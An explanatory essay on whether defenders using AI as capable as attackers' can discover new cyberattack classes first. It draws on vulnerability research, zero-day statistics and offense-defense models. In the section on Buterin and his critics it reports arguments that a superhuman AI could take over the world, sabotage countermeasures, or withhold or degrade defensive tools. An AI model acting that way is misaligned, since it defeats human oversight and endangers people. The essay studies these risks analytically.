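# Whether equally capable defensive AI can find new attack classes before attackers do

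## What counts as a new attack class, and what it means to find it first

Attackers look for ways to break into computer systems, and defenders try to close them off first. Both sides now use artificial intelligence for the search. Most of the flaws they look for are of familiar kinds, because programmers have been making the same sorts of mistakes for decades. But occasionally someone discovers a kind of attack that nobody had guarded against because nobody knew it was possible. If attackers get an AI that can make such discoveries, can defenders with an equally capable AI make them first?

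Behind the question is the worry that a superhuman hacker could use methods its victims have never thought of. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes the general form of this worry. A person from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know the physics that makes it work. An agent that knows facts its opponents lack can similarly win with moves they could not have invented and would not understand even if they saw them in advance. The size of this advantage depends on the domain. No intelligence can beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, because the game is small enough for humans to play perfectly. Computer systems are a much larger domain that includes hardware, networks and people as well as programs.

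The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave a concrete example of this worry in 2021. In Schneier on Security's *When AIs Start Hacking*, he described an AI in a football simulation that learned to kick the ball out of play, because the goalkeeper then had to throw it back in and leave the goal open. He expected AI to find similar loopholes in software, tax codes and financial markets, and he expected that some would always come as a surprise. But he also pointed out that defenders can use the same discoveries to fix the loopholes. A defender with the attacker's AI has access to the same expertise. How much that helps depends on what counts as a "new" attack, what it means to find one "first", and how equal two owners of the same AI are.

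### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone break its security rules, for example by reading other people's files or running commands on a machine they do not own. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard. The AI company Anthropic asked two of its models to write exploits for the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and the newer Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

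A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits or knows of before its maker has a fix. Official definitions differ slightly. The *zero day attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, covers attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's state information technology agency (VITA), also counts flaws that nobody has disclosed to the maker or that merely lack a fix. Specialists call a flaw an N-day once a fix exists but many systems still lack it. A flaw is exploited "in the wild" when attackers use it against real targets, as opposed to a research demonstration.

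All these terms describe who knows about a flaw and when. The flaw itself need not be unusual. A zero-day may be one of thousands of examples of a mistake that has been in textbooks for twenty years.

### SQL injection as an example of a class

An attack class is a family of attacks that share one underlying cause and recur across unrelated systems. SQL injection is an example. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. When a visitor types a name into a search box, the website builds a command around it, roughly "find every item with this name", and sends it to the database. If the site doesn't separate the visitor's text from the rest of the command, a visitor can type in SQL and the database will run it. The underlying cause is that the system treats untrusted text as a command.

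The non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of such weaknesses. According to its entry on SQL injection, MITRE's *CWE-89*, an intruder may be able to read or alter the data, or log in as somebody else without a password. In 2008 attackers used a single piece of text that worked against many different programs to compromise a large number of web servers. In July 2026 a public vulnerability database listed 27,427 records under SQL injection (GCVE's *CWE-89*), some of them possibly duplicates.

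The remedy also applies across the class. A programmer can try to filter suspicious characters out of one search box, but MITRE warns that lists of forbidden characters are full of loopholes. A parameterised query is better because it passes the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text only as text, whatever it contains. Someone who understands the class can therefore change how people write database code, rather than just repair one flawed website.

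How broadly to define a class is partly a matter of choice. MITRE lists SQL injection under a broader heading, "injection", and lists a narrower entry for one programming library under SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes four levels of abstraction for weaknesses (pillar, class, base and variant), and SQL injection is a "base" weakness, not a "class". MITRE uses "variant" to mean a weakness specific to a particular language or technology. Vulnerability researchers more often use it to mean a vulnerability that shares its cause or code pattern with a known one, and they use "variant analysis" to mean a systematic search for variants that starts from one known vulnerability.

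### A ladder of novelty

Attacks that deserve the word "new" at all differ in how much about them is new. From least to most:

1. Another instance of a known class. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic pointed Claude at Ghost, a popular program for publishing websites, and it turned up a SQL injection flaw, as the security researcher Thomas Ptacek recounted in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026).
2. A variant of a known bug. In 2020 attackers exploited a flaw in the way Apple's operating systems pass messages between programs. Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi started from that flaw, searched for relatives and found a close one.
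3. A new technique within a known class. FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones in 2021, began from an integer overflow, a very old kind of mistake in which a number outgrows the space set aside for it. The exploit that its makers built on this mistake was among the most sophisticated that Google's specialists had seen. The HTTP Terminator, an AI system that James Kettle presented in *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026), also belongs here.
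4. A new class. SQL injection was one in the late 1990s, when researchers first described it.
5. A new principle that yields several classes. Modern processors guess what a program will do next and start on it early, a shortcut known as speculative execution. Spectre, which researchers revealed in 2018, used this guesswork to leak secrets. No single line of code was at fault, as Lawfare explained: the leak came from correct parts working together. Researchers have since found several more kinds of processor attack on the same principle.

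The boundaries of an attack class are not sharp. *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* (Kettle, 2025) announced several new "classes" of HTTP desync attack, which makes a website lose track of where one visitor's request ends and the next begins. A year later, Kettle called desync as a whole an attack class. He offers a useful test for telling a discovery from a one-off bug, which is whether a single trick works on servers from several different makers.

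Much of the disagreement over whether AI finds "novel" attacks comes from people having different levels of novelty in mind. Ptacek predicted that anyone would soon be able to find zero-days by pointing an AI agent at a program's source code. The best vulnerability researcher he knew agreed but was not much impressed, expecting the results to be variations on well-documented themes. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) said more bluntly that the AI was finding instances of existing classes and nothing really new.

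Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that has been tested about as heavily as any software. Reviewers and automated testing tools had missed the flaw for sixteen years, so the find was new. But the flaw belongs to one of the oldest classes, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Carlini and colleagues also care about novelty because a model may have memorised a known flaw during training, and a flaw that nobody had found rules this out. A flaw that is new in this sense can still be on the lowest rung of the ladder.

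Attacks that rank low on novelty can still be dangerous. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, tracks zero-days that attackers have used. Maddie Stone reviewed the 58 cases from 2021 in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*. Thirty-nine were memory corruption, mostly of well-known types, and only two cases stood out as novel. One was the FORCEDENTRY exploit, and the other was a companion flaw that broke out of the iPhone's protective "sandbox" through logic errors alone, which was rare but not unheard of. Even these two were new techniques rather than new classes, so attackers were succeeding without a new class.

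Stone could count only the attacks that somebody noticed and made public. A new kind of attack is presumably the hardest to notice, so the real share may be higher than two in 58. Still, a defender who had eliminated the known classes and their variants would have stopped nearly everything on her list. The fear of the superhuman hacker is about the top two rungs, where the fewest cases are recorded and where one discovery can make many unrelated systems vulnerable at once.

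### Three ways of being first

Defenders may be the first to discover an attack, to disclose it (to the maker or to the public), or to protect systems against it. Being first in one of these ways doesn't guarantee being first in the others. Wang and Chi found an Apple flaw in December 2020 and presented it at a conference in April 2021, after noticing that Apple had repaired it in test versions of its next systems. Stone reports that attackers still used the flaw in 2021 against Macs running an older system, with the same technique the two researchers had shown.

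In this case the researchers may well have found the flaw first, but attackers do not publish the dates of their discoveries. The attackers may have learned of the flaw from the conference talk, or they may have found it independently, which researchers call rediscovery or a bug collision. The talk came before any public sign of the attack, so the defenders were probably first to disclose the flaw. Being first in either sense did not help the owners of the older Macs.

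Whether defenders are first in this last and most important sense depends on two lengths of time. The head start is the time during which defenders can search with a capability that attackers do not yet have. Fix time runs from the discovery of a flaw until the systems at risk are safe from it. If fix time is longer than the head start, attackers may gain the capability before those systems are safe, even if defenders found the flaw first. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that few others could use, and it had found thousands of serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues reported that software maintainers had by then fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, partly because people had to check each report before it went out.

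Releasing a patch does not always stop attacks. Attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, which helps them against everyone who has not yet installed it. Sometimes the patch does not work. The first zero-day detected in 2022, for example, bypassed Microsoft's incomplete fix for a 2021 Windows flaw.

### Who the defenders are

"The defender" is several parties with different powers. Software makers have the source code and can write the fix. They also receive reports from their products in use, which help them spot attacks. In 2021, makers caught 17 of Stone's 58 zero-days in their own products, up from five the year before. Independent researchers, such as Wang, Chi and Kettle, usually cannot repair what they find, but they can compare the products of many makers. This matters because someone can recognize an attack class only when they see the same fault in unrelated systems.

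AI companies are the newcomers. They decide who gets a model and when, so they can deliberately give defenders a head start. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers before similar models became widely available. The last group is the organisations that run the software, such as hospitals, banks and town councils. Their systems are not safe until they have installed the fix, and Ptacek notes that for some equipment this means somebody has to drive to the site and press a button. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, imagine that such organisations may one day use AI to patch products without waiting for the maker, though they admit that this raises awkward questions about compatibility and liability.

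One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, writes widely used software, builds AI models and runs Project Zero. More often, one party has to share a discovery with another before it protects anyone.

### What "equally capable" leaves open

Here, "equally capable" means that the two sides have AI of the same skill, though they still differ in many other ways.

Computing power is the clearest case. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The successful run cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed. Someone with the same model but only enough money for twenty runs would most likely have missed the flaw.

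Flaws are easier to find in source code, so Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that open-source programs will draw the most attacks. Makers of closed software can search source code that outsiders don't see, but this advantage is shrinking because Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program and search it for flaws.

The need for permission, however, favours attackers. Anthropic's researchers followed the rules of each maker's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, and studied closed software offline. Kettle directed his system at websites that authorise testing. Criminals ignore such limits, although a system's owner can test it from the inside, which few attackers can do.

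The user's expertise also matters. Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that today's models can attack with little guidance, but all do better with skilled users. The gap between skilled and unskilled users may already be small for familiar kinds of flaw, since Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The gap could remain wider for less familiar kinds. Ptacek's unimpressed colleague pointed out that experts have never written down a lot of what they know, and a user who has that knowledge can supply it to the model.

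The last inequality is effort. Until recently, skilled attackers focused on browsers and phones, where a successful attack was worth most, and largely ignored routers, printers and hospital equipment. Ptacek argues that this scarcity of expert attention has protected such devices as much as any engineering, and that it is ending because attackers with AI can target everything. Defenders can search everything too, but an equally capable AI will help protect a printer only if someone decides to use it on one.

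## The argument that defenders with the same AI can search first

If attackers and defenders have the same AI, defenders could discover anything that attackers could discover with it. This is the core of the optimistic answer, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has stated it most boldly. *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, describes how Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last hope to find them all.

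Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Finding a flaw is the same task for an attacker and a defender.
2. Two sides with equal AI are equally good at that task.
3. Defenders have further advantages, such as the source code and earlier access to new models.
4. Defenders can fix the flaws they find, and a fixed flaw is no longer of use to anyone.
5. So defenders can empty the pool of flaws before attackers reach it.

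The conclusion also requires that the pool is finite and that it refills more slowly than defenders drain it.

### The same task, but not always the same skill

The first premise is true of finding flaws in code, because attackers and defenders both have to work out where a program mishandles hostile input. It is not true of everything that happens after an attacker gets in. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that keeping a foothold on someone else's machine is quite a different job from noticing the foothold and removing it. An AI could be good at one and poor at the other. The symmetry argument therefore covers discovery, but the claim that the two sides are equal in the rest of an attack would need separate evidence.

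The second premise is weaker, because the same model performs very differently depending on the tools and budget its users give it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave AI agents twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no source code and no hint about where to look, and a report counted only if it came with a program that crashed Windows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer flaws when the researchers took away its disassembler, a tool that makes machine code easier to read. With either of two commercial disassemblers, it found about a fifth more flaws than with a free one. Sol also found 22 new flaws in the middle third of its budget and 43 in the last third, so stopping early would have missed the most productive part of the search.

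### What defenders have that attackers lack

Makers of closed software can read source code that outsiders cannot, but outsiders can still find many flaws without it. Kim and colleagues' agents found 146 Windows flaws that were still present in a version released nine months later, even though Microsoft has the source code and had kept repairing the same components, fixing at least 228 other flaws. Source code still helps. Sol found 37% fewer flaws without "symbols", the names that programmers gave to functions and data, and these are only a small part of what source code contains. With open-source programs, defenders lose this advantage because both sides can read the same code.

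Defenders can learn from design documents what a system is supposed to do, while attackers have to work it out themselves. But this knowledge has limits, and Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once led hacking operations at the US National Security Agency, as saying that network owners know which technologies they intended to use, while his team knew which ones were actually in use.

Defenders who get early access to a new model have better AI than attackers for as long as the head start lasts. Roughly 50 organisations got Mythos Preview first under Project Glasswing, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Attackers who rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run in private, are also at a disadvantage if Kim and colleagues' test is a guide. Each of the three open-weight models found 13 to 19 flaws, while the leading closed models found 25 to 116. But weaker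 models can sometimes find particular flaws that stronger systems found first. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 vulnerabilities that the researchers' company had already discovered with its own AI system, and the best model found 65 of them in four attempts. The researchers told the models which files to read, though, which removed much of the work.

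Permission to test helps most on live systems. Lohn explains that a network's owner can monitor almost anything on it and scan a gigabyte of software without hiding. The owner can also run the largest model they can afford. An intruder who scanned the same gigabyte, or copied it elsewhere to scan, would risk discovery. These advantages don't protect a product that anyone can buy or download, because an attacker can study a copy at home for months unnoticed.

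Defenders also have more people and money than attackers. Nearly everyone has something to defend and relatively few people attack, so Lohn expects defenders to gain more from sharing discoveries. Attackers who share a trick risk warning their targets. Schneier on Security adds that defenders who share can split the cost of searching. But attackers also spread their costs, because a single flaw in a popular product gives them many targets. Defenders' money is also unevenly distributed. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the dual use gap* objects that when people say "AI will defend us", it matters who "us" is. A three-person company or a volunteer who maintains a program alone does not have a large bank's resources.

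A maker can also search new code before anyone outside has a copy, which gives makers of closed software a clear head start. Adkins and colleagues imagine AI that finds and repairs flaws as a routine stage of software development, before the product ships. But a check is only as good as the model that performs it. Mozilla had already scanned Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in version 148. Version 150 then included the 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla may have searched more widely the second time, but a newer model can evidently find flaws in software that passed an earlier check, and by then the software is on millions of machines.

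Defenders' most valuable advantage against new attack classes is the power to redesign the system, because a good design can stop attacks that nobody has thought of. Lohn compares defenders to an army that digs trenches and puts its artillery on hilltops, and he notes that digital terrain is easier to reshape than land. One method is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* reports that in May 2026 Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was "much more optimistic" about secure code than the many people who claimed that AI bug-finding would make it impossible. His main reason was that AI can help with such proofs, and he proposed building systems around a small verified core and confining the less important parts in sandboxes.

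However, a proof covers only the properties in its specification. Proving that a program never prints a password would not have stopped Spectre from leaking it through the processor. Redesign also takes a lot of work. Mozilla led the industry in adopting Rust, a programming language that prevents some very common kinds of flaw, but Mozilla cannot stop all its other work to rewrite decades of older code.

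### Whether repairs can empty the pool

A defender who finds a flaw can repair it and, as Schneier on Security puts it, "deny it to attackers forever", while an attacker has to hope that nobody else finds and repairs it. The fourth premise is important because this effect lasts. Schneier is less confident that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair takes more testing and a broader understanding of the program. Some internet-connected devices have no security team to write updates, and some cannot be updated at all. Hardware flaws, such as those exploited by Spectre, can also be hard to fix. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) endorses Mozilla's optimism only on the assumption that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

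Even if defenders fix every flaw they find, they may never run out of flaws to find. Mozilla believes they will, because people designed Firefox in modules so that other people could reason about it, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. The company had seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds. But Mozilla's experience with one browser and a couple of models is little evidence about systems that nobody designed to be understood as a whole. Mozilla itself warns in a footnote that software may outgrow human comprehension as AI writes more of it.

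Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that undiscovered flaws remain, at least in Windows, since Sol was finding them faster than before when its budget ran out. People also keep writing new software, which can add more. Schneier on Security predicts that AI will clear away the obvious flaws first, leaving flaws that are harder to find and worth more to attackers.

Lohn leaves the outcome open. He cites the usual view that no system can keep out a top attacker who is patient enough, which suggests that expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. But that conclusion depends on many flaws and techniques remaining undiscovered. Defenders working at the scale of AI might find and fix most of them, and then even superhuman attackers would come away "empty handed".

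### Running the attackers' own model

The symmetry argument is strongest when defenders can run the same model that attackers will use. They can give it an attacker's instructions, point it at their own systems and fix whatever it finds, instead of having to imagine what a superhuman hacker would do. This responds directly to Arbital's worry about moves that an opponent could never have invented. People from the eleventh century could not have invented the air conditioner, but that would matter less if they had an adviser who knew the physics.

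Searching first helps defenders only to the extent that two searches with the same model find the same things. Reports from the Linux project suggest that they often do. Willy Tarreau, a programmer quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), said that the Linux kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week, but by April 2026 received five to ten a day. Two people reporting the same flaw had never happened before, but now happened daily. According to the kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers using AI often find the same flaw on the same day. Torvalds, who leads the project, considers flaws found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

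Some of this is due to volume, since about twenty times as many reports make about four hundred times as many pairs that might match. The list also leaves out any flaw found only by one attacker who kept quiet, so it can't be used to count those flaws.

Experiments that repeat the same search give more mixed results. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports two runs for each of several models. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the confirmed flaws found in either run were found in both. Simecek and colleagues ran each of their models four times and found that a single run recovered on average 68% of what the four runs found together. Overlap would probably be lower across a whole program, because a model that has to choose which files to read can choose different ones each time.

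The overlap between two searches may be smallest for unusual flaws, where it matters most. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same code five times. Of the flaws they found that a conventional scanner also reports, 85% turned up in all five scans, compared with only 14% of the models' other reports. Many of those other reports may have been false alarms, so the contrast doesn't prove much about real flaws. But if real flaws follow the same pattern, two searches will agree less on unusual flaws than on those that older tools already catch.

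Models differ in which flaws they find, even when they read the same code. Kim and colleagues examined 110 cases in which a model found a previously unknown Windows flaw. In 77 of them, another model had looked at the same code after no more work than the first, but never reported a flaw there.

Defenders can compensate by searching repeatedly and with several models, which need not cost much. In Simecek and colleagues' test, twelve runs divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four runs of the best single model found 65 for $128. All ten models together still missed at least ten of the 95 flaws. Defenders who run the attackers' model can therefore expect to find much, but not all, of what attackers would find with it.

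These experiments count individual flaws, mostly of familiar kinds. Defenders can close off a whole new attack class without finding the same flaw as the attackers. They can find an example in a different product, provided somebody recognises that it belongs to a new class. But discovering a class may take an unusual line of thought that occurs in only a few runs in thousands, in which case the two sides could easily discover different classes.

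### Buterin and his critics

Years before today's models existed, Schneier (2021) argued in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that AI hacking will favour defence in the long run, because people can use it to repair software, tax codes and financial systems before putting them into use. He expected the transition to be dangerous, since AI would meanwhile attack all the older systems that nobody had checked this way. A dangerous transition followed by a safer future is compatible with both of his later positions, though they look like a change of mind. In October 2025 he, Adkins and Evron feared that AI would tip the balance completely towards attackers, and six months later he agreed with Mozilla.

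In July 2025 Buterin applied the argument to a far more powerful attacker. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which a superhuman AI takes control of the world and wipes out humanity in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) republished Buterin's reply with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He wanted to see what would happen if both sides had such powers.

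Buterin believes that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence, contrary to the common view that true security is a lost cause. As evidence he cites better sandboxing and a falling number of bugs per thousand lines in the best code, though the bug figures come from a survey by an AI research tool. His main argument is that if good bug-finding AI were openly available, developers would routinely run it on their code and remove the flaws before release. He accepts that if only attackers had a superintelligent bug finder, they would find plenty of flaws in the short term.

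Buterin expects some bugs to survive even in the long run, either because people will prefer new features to safety in unimportant software or because human intentions are complicated and hard to describe accurately. He thinks neither kind would let an attacker take over "the thing keeping us alive". The second kind may be more serious than he allows, because new attack classes often exploit something the designers never thought to forbid. Spectre, for example, worked on processors that were doing what their makers intended. Buterin does call for much stricter standards in hardware as well as software, and he admits he is more optimistic than most experts.

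He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs thinking at 2,400 times human speed cannot write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. But the AIs' ability to avoid these flaws would help defenders only if some of the AIs worked for them. Kokotajlo and Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, deny that any would, and so deny that the two sides would have equal capability.

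Kokotajlo expects power to have become concentrated in very few hands by then. He agrees that a rival company with trustworthy AI could prepare against any particular plan of attack. But if its AI were six months behind, he fears it would lose, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the weaker one had missed, or sabotage the countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expects making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

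Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", since it would take years to roll out physical infrastructure and years for an AI to take over. He accepts that capability may be unequal but denies that the gap would be decisive. The two were discussing Buterin's ideas for stopping engineered diseases, and Davidson's answer is less reassuring about computers, because an attacker can exploit a software flaw without building anything physical. Defenders have to do most of the slow work, which is installing fixes on many machines. In six months, an attacker with better AI could do a great deal of damage through flaws that the defenders' AI cannot yet find.

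Kokotajlo also doubts that equality in computer security would be enough. He argues that even if France's power grid and networks withstood superintelligent hacking, the country would still have to defeat an enormous army of robots and drones.

Demski objects that the defenders would have no independent AI. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and any defensive technology would have to come from them. They could fail to produce a tool that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it. More companies might not help, because they would all train their AIs by similar methods on similar data. This creates a tension in the symmetry argument, because defenders want an AI similar enough to the attackers' AI to find the same flaws, but two very similar AIs may also share the same faults. As a partial check, Davidson suggests asking human experts for their fifty best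 defensive ideas and becoming suspicious if the AI has missed a great one. Kokotajlo doubts that people could agree on which omissions were suspicious. Demski's objection is much weaker when the attackers are human criminals who merely use AI as a tool, since the defenders' copy of the model would have no reason to take the criminals' side.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, raised a more general doubt before reading Buterin's post. He asked where to find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences. On this view, equal capability is not enough, because people seldom build defences until after the harm, and often not even then. Mozilla is a counterexample, since it searched its browser with Mythos Preview while few others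 had the model. But Mozilla has a team dedicated to keeping Firefox secure, while many internet-connected devices run software that nobody maintains.

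## The argument that attackers need one opening while defenders must close them all

Even a defender as well staffed as Mozilla has to find every dangerous flaw, while an attacker can succeed with one that Mozilla missed. Security specialists repeat this so often that a critic, the engineer Alex Gaynor, called his reply *The worst truism in information security*. Applied to AI that can discover new kinds of attack, the argument is:

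1. A system has many channels, meaning separate routes by which an attacker could break its security rules.
2. One open channel is enough for the attacker.
3. Defenders cannot list channels that they have not imagined, so they will leave some of them open.
4. Therefore attackers keep an advantage even if both sides have equally skilled AI.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows why such a list is hard to complete. Its engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it. As Schneier on Security pointed out in 2021, anyone who knows the story can forbid that trick. But people never manage to spell out everything they take for granted, so "there will always be unanticipated hacks".

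However, defenders can sometimes close a channel without having thought of it. A sandbox, for example, confines a program whatever the program does. A channel that attackers haven't thought of either is harmless for now. The argument is therefore strongest when an attacker thinks of a channel that defenders neither foresaw nor blocked by luck or good design.

### The arithmetic of many channels

Suppose a system has *k* channels and defenders close each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they close all of them is then *p*^*k*.

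With 20 channels and *p* = 0.95, defenders have a 36% chance of closing every channel, so they will leave at least one open in nearly two cases out of three. Raising *p* to 0.99 lifts the chance of closing them all to 82%, and reaching 95% would require a *p* of about 0.997. With 100 channels, even *p* = 0.99 gives only a 37% chance.

Nobody knows the true values of *k* and *p* for a real system, but the formula shows how quickly small failure rates add up. It also favors defenders, because it assumes that they have worked on every channel. Suppose they know of 20 channels and close each with a probability of 99%, but a twenty-first that nobody has imagined has an even chance of being closed by accident. The chance that all 21 are closed is 41%. Perfecting the work on the 20 known channels would raise it only to 50%. To raise it further, defenders would have to imagine the missing channel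 or use a design that happens to block it.

### When channels share a cause

Real channels are seldom independent, and this can help defenders a great deal. In the extreme case, one decision closes all 20 channels or leaves all 20 open, so the chance that all are closed is *p*, or 95% in the first example. More realistically, the 20 channels might belong to four attack classes of five channels each, with one remedy closing each class, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. At *p* = 0.95, the defenders then have to succeed four times instead of 20, and they have an 81% chance of doing so.

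The average number of open channels is one in all of these cases. When channels share a cause, failures cluster, so defenders fail less often but each failure is worse. Lohn cites faulty code on a popular instruction website, which many programmers may copy. He adds that an AI that learned the same fault and wrote a large share of the world's code could repeat it even more consistently. Defenders could ask their AI to vary its designs so that failures cluster less.

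Dependence can also work against defenders, for example when guarding one channel takes staff away from another. In the worst case, no two channels fail together, and the chance that all 20 are closed can fall to zero at *p* = 0.95. At *p* = 0.99, that chance is still at least 80%, only slightly lower than if the failures were independent. Dependence among the channels they know about can therefore do little harm to defenders this reliable.

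Attackers also choose where to strike. *Core Collapse* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, compares two ways to steal a company's data. In its example, a direct attack on the database succeeds once in a billion attempts, while tricking a developer and using the passwords stored in their browser succeeds about once in 2,200. More protection for the database would barely change the company's risk. By the same reasoning, a defender who finds and closes an exotic new attack class may gain little if stolen passwords still work.

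### Whether equal effort favours the attacker

Attackers have to search for open channels too, though the arithmetic so far has assumed they would find any that exist. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson worked out what happens when both sides search. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who wants to break into the British Army's computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of researchers and 10 million hours.

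After a year Paddy has found one bug. Anderson says Brian has found 100,000, which gives Brian a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson's starting figures actually imply 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which strengthens his point. Brian has put in 10,000 times as much effort as Paddy and will probably still lose, because different testers find different bugs.

Anderson saw ways out of this "statistical trap". If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than Brian needs. Defenders can also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely, but this makes work harder for the developers whom software companies want to attract. More promisingly, one repair may remove many bugs. If half of the dangerous ones are stack overflows, a kind of memory error, a new compiler (the tool that translates source code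 into a runnable program) might eliminate them all.

Brian fails mainly because he has searched so little of the pool. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens as both sides search more. In its simplest version, a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds that the defender has missed, an expected *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

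If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect to hold 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds five, that figure reaches its maximum of 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. More capable AI on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that this result depends on a fixed system having a finite number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that defenders do better if the two sides tend to discover the same flaws, and they thought automated tools might make that more common.

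A new attack class can undo this progress. Suppose the defenders believe they have found nine flaws out of ten, but the system also contains 90 flaws of a kind that nobody has recognised. Once both sides learn to look for that kind, there are 100 flaws to find. If each side finds nine of them at random, the attacker can expect 8.2 usable flaws instead of 0.9. The defenders have now found only a small share of the flaws, and at that stage equal effort favours the attacker.

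Lohn gives a more extreme example, in which the defenders' AI is much better than the attackers'. The defenders' AI finds and blocks a million possible techniques and flaws, while the attackers' AI finds only a thousand. If any of the thousand is missing from the million, the attackers have a way in. Even if each had a 99.9% chance of being on the defenders' list, the attackers would have a 63% chance of finding a gap. But Lohn points out that the example assumes both sides draw at random. A better AI might instead find everything a weaker one finds and more, in which case attackers would need an equally capable AI to have a chance.

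### Several barriers in a row

Gaynor objects that the truism equates a flaw with a successful attack. An attacker usually has to get past several barriers. If there are four, and the attacker has an even chance at each, the attack succeeds only about 6% of the time.

Attackers can try again, though. At least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds 72% of the time. Defenders can respond with more barriers, and eight of them would bring the figure for 20 attempts down to about 8%. Cloud Security Alliance combines the two effects in a formula:

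P(breach) = 1 − ∏(over paths) [1 − ∏(over layers) *b*]

Here *b* is the chance of getting past one layer, and ∏ means "multiply together". If each path has three layers and each layer stops nine attacks in ten, an attack along that path succeeds once in a thousand attempts. With 100 such paths, the chance of a breach is 9.5%. These numbers are illustrative. The Cloud Security Alliance compares the formula to the Drake equation, a rough calculation of how many civilisations might exist in our galaxy.

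Both calculations assume independence, and without it the attacker's chances may be higher or lower than calculated. If one trick defeats all four barriers, the attack succeeds 50% of the time instead of 6%. If a barrier that stopped an attacker once will always stop that attacker, 20 attempts are no better than one. Twenty copies of the same AI trying the same ideas would probably succeed more often than one attempt but less often than 20 independent ones.

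#### Detection and containment

Failed attempts can also hurt the attacker. If one failure in four leads defenders to discover the attacker and shut them out for good, the attacker's chance of succeeding within 20 attempts falls from 72% to 21%. Lohn likewise notes that a failure does an attacker little harm unless it reveals their methods or equipment. Exposure is a serious risk for someone with a new attack class, because a single careless use could reveal it to every defender.

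Defenders can also detect attackers after a break-in. Lohn observes that attackers who want to stay inside a network may have to succeed repeatedly, because defenders keep finding and expelling them. At this stage the defender needs to notice only one suspicious action, but an AI that finishes its work in minutes leaves less time to notice it.

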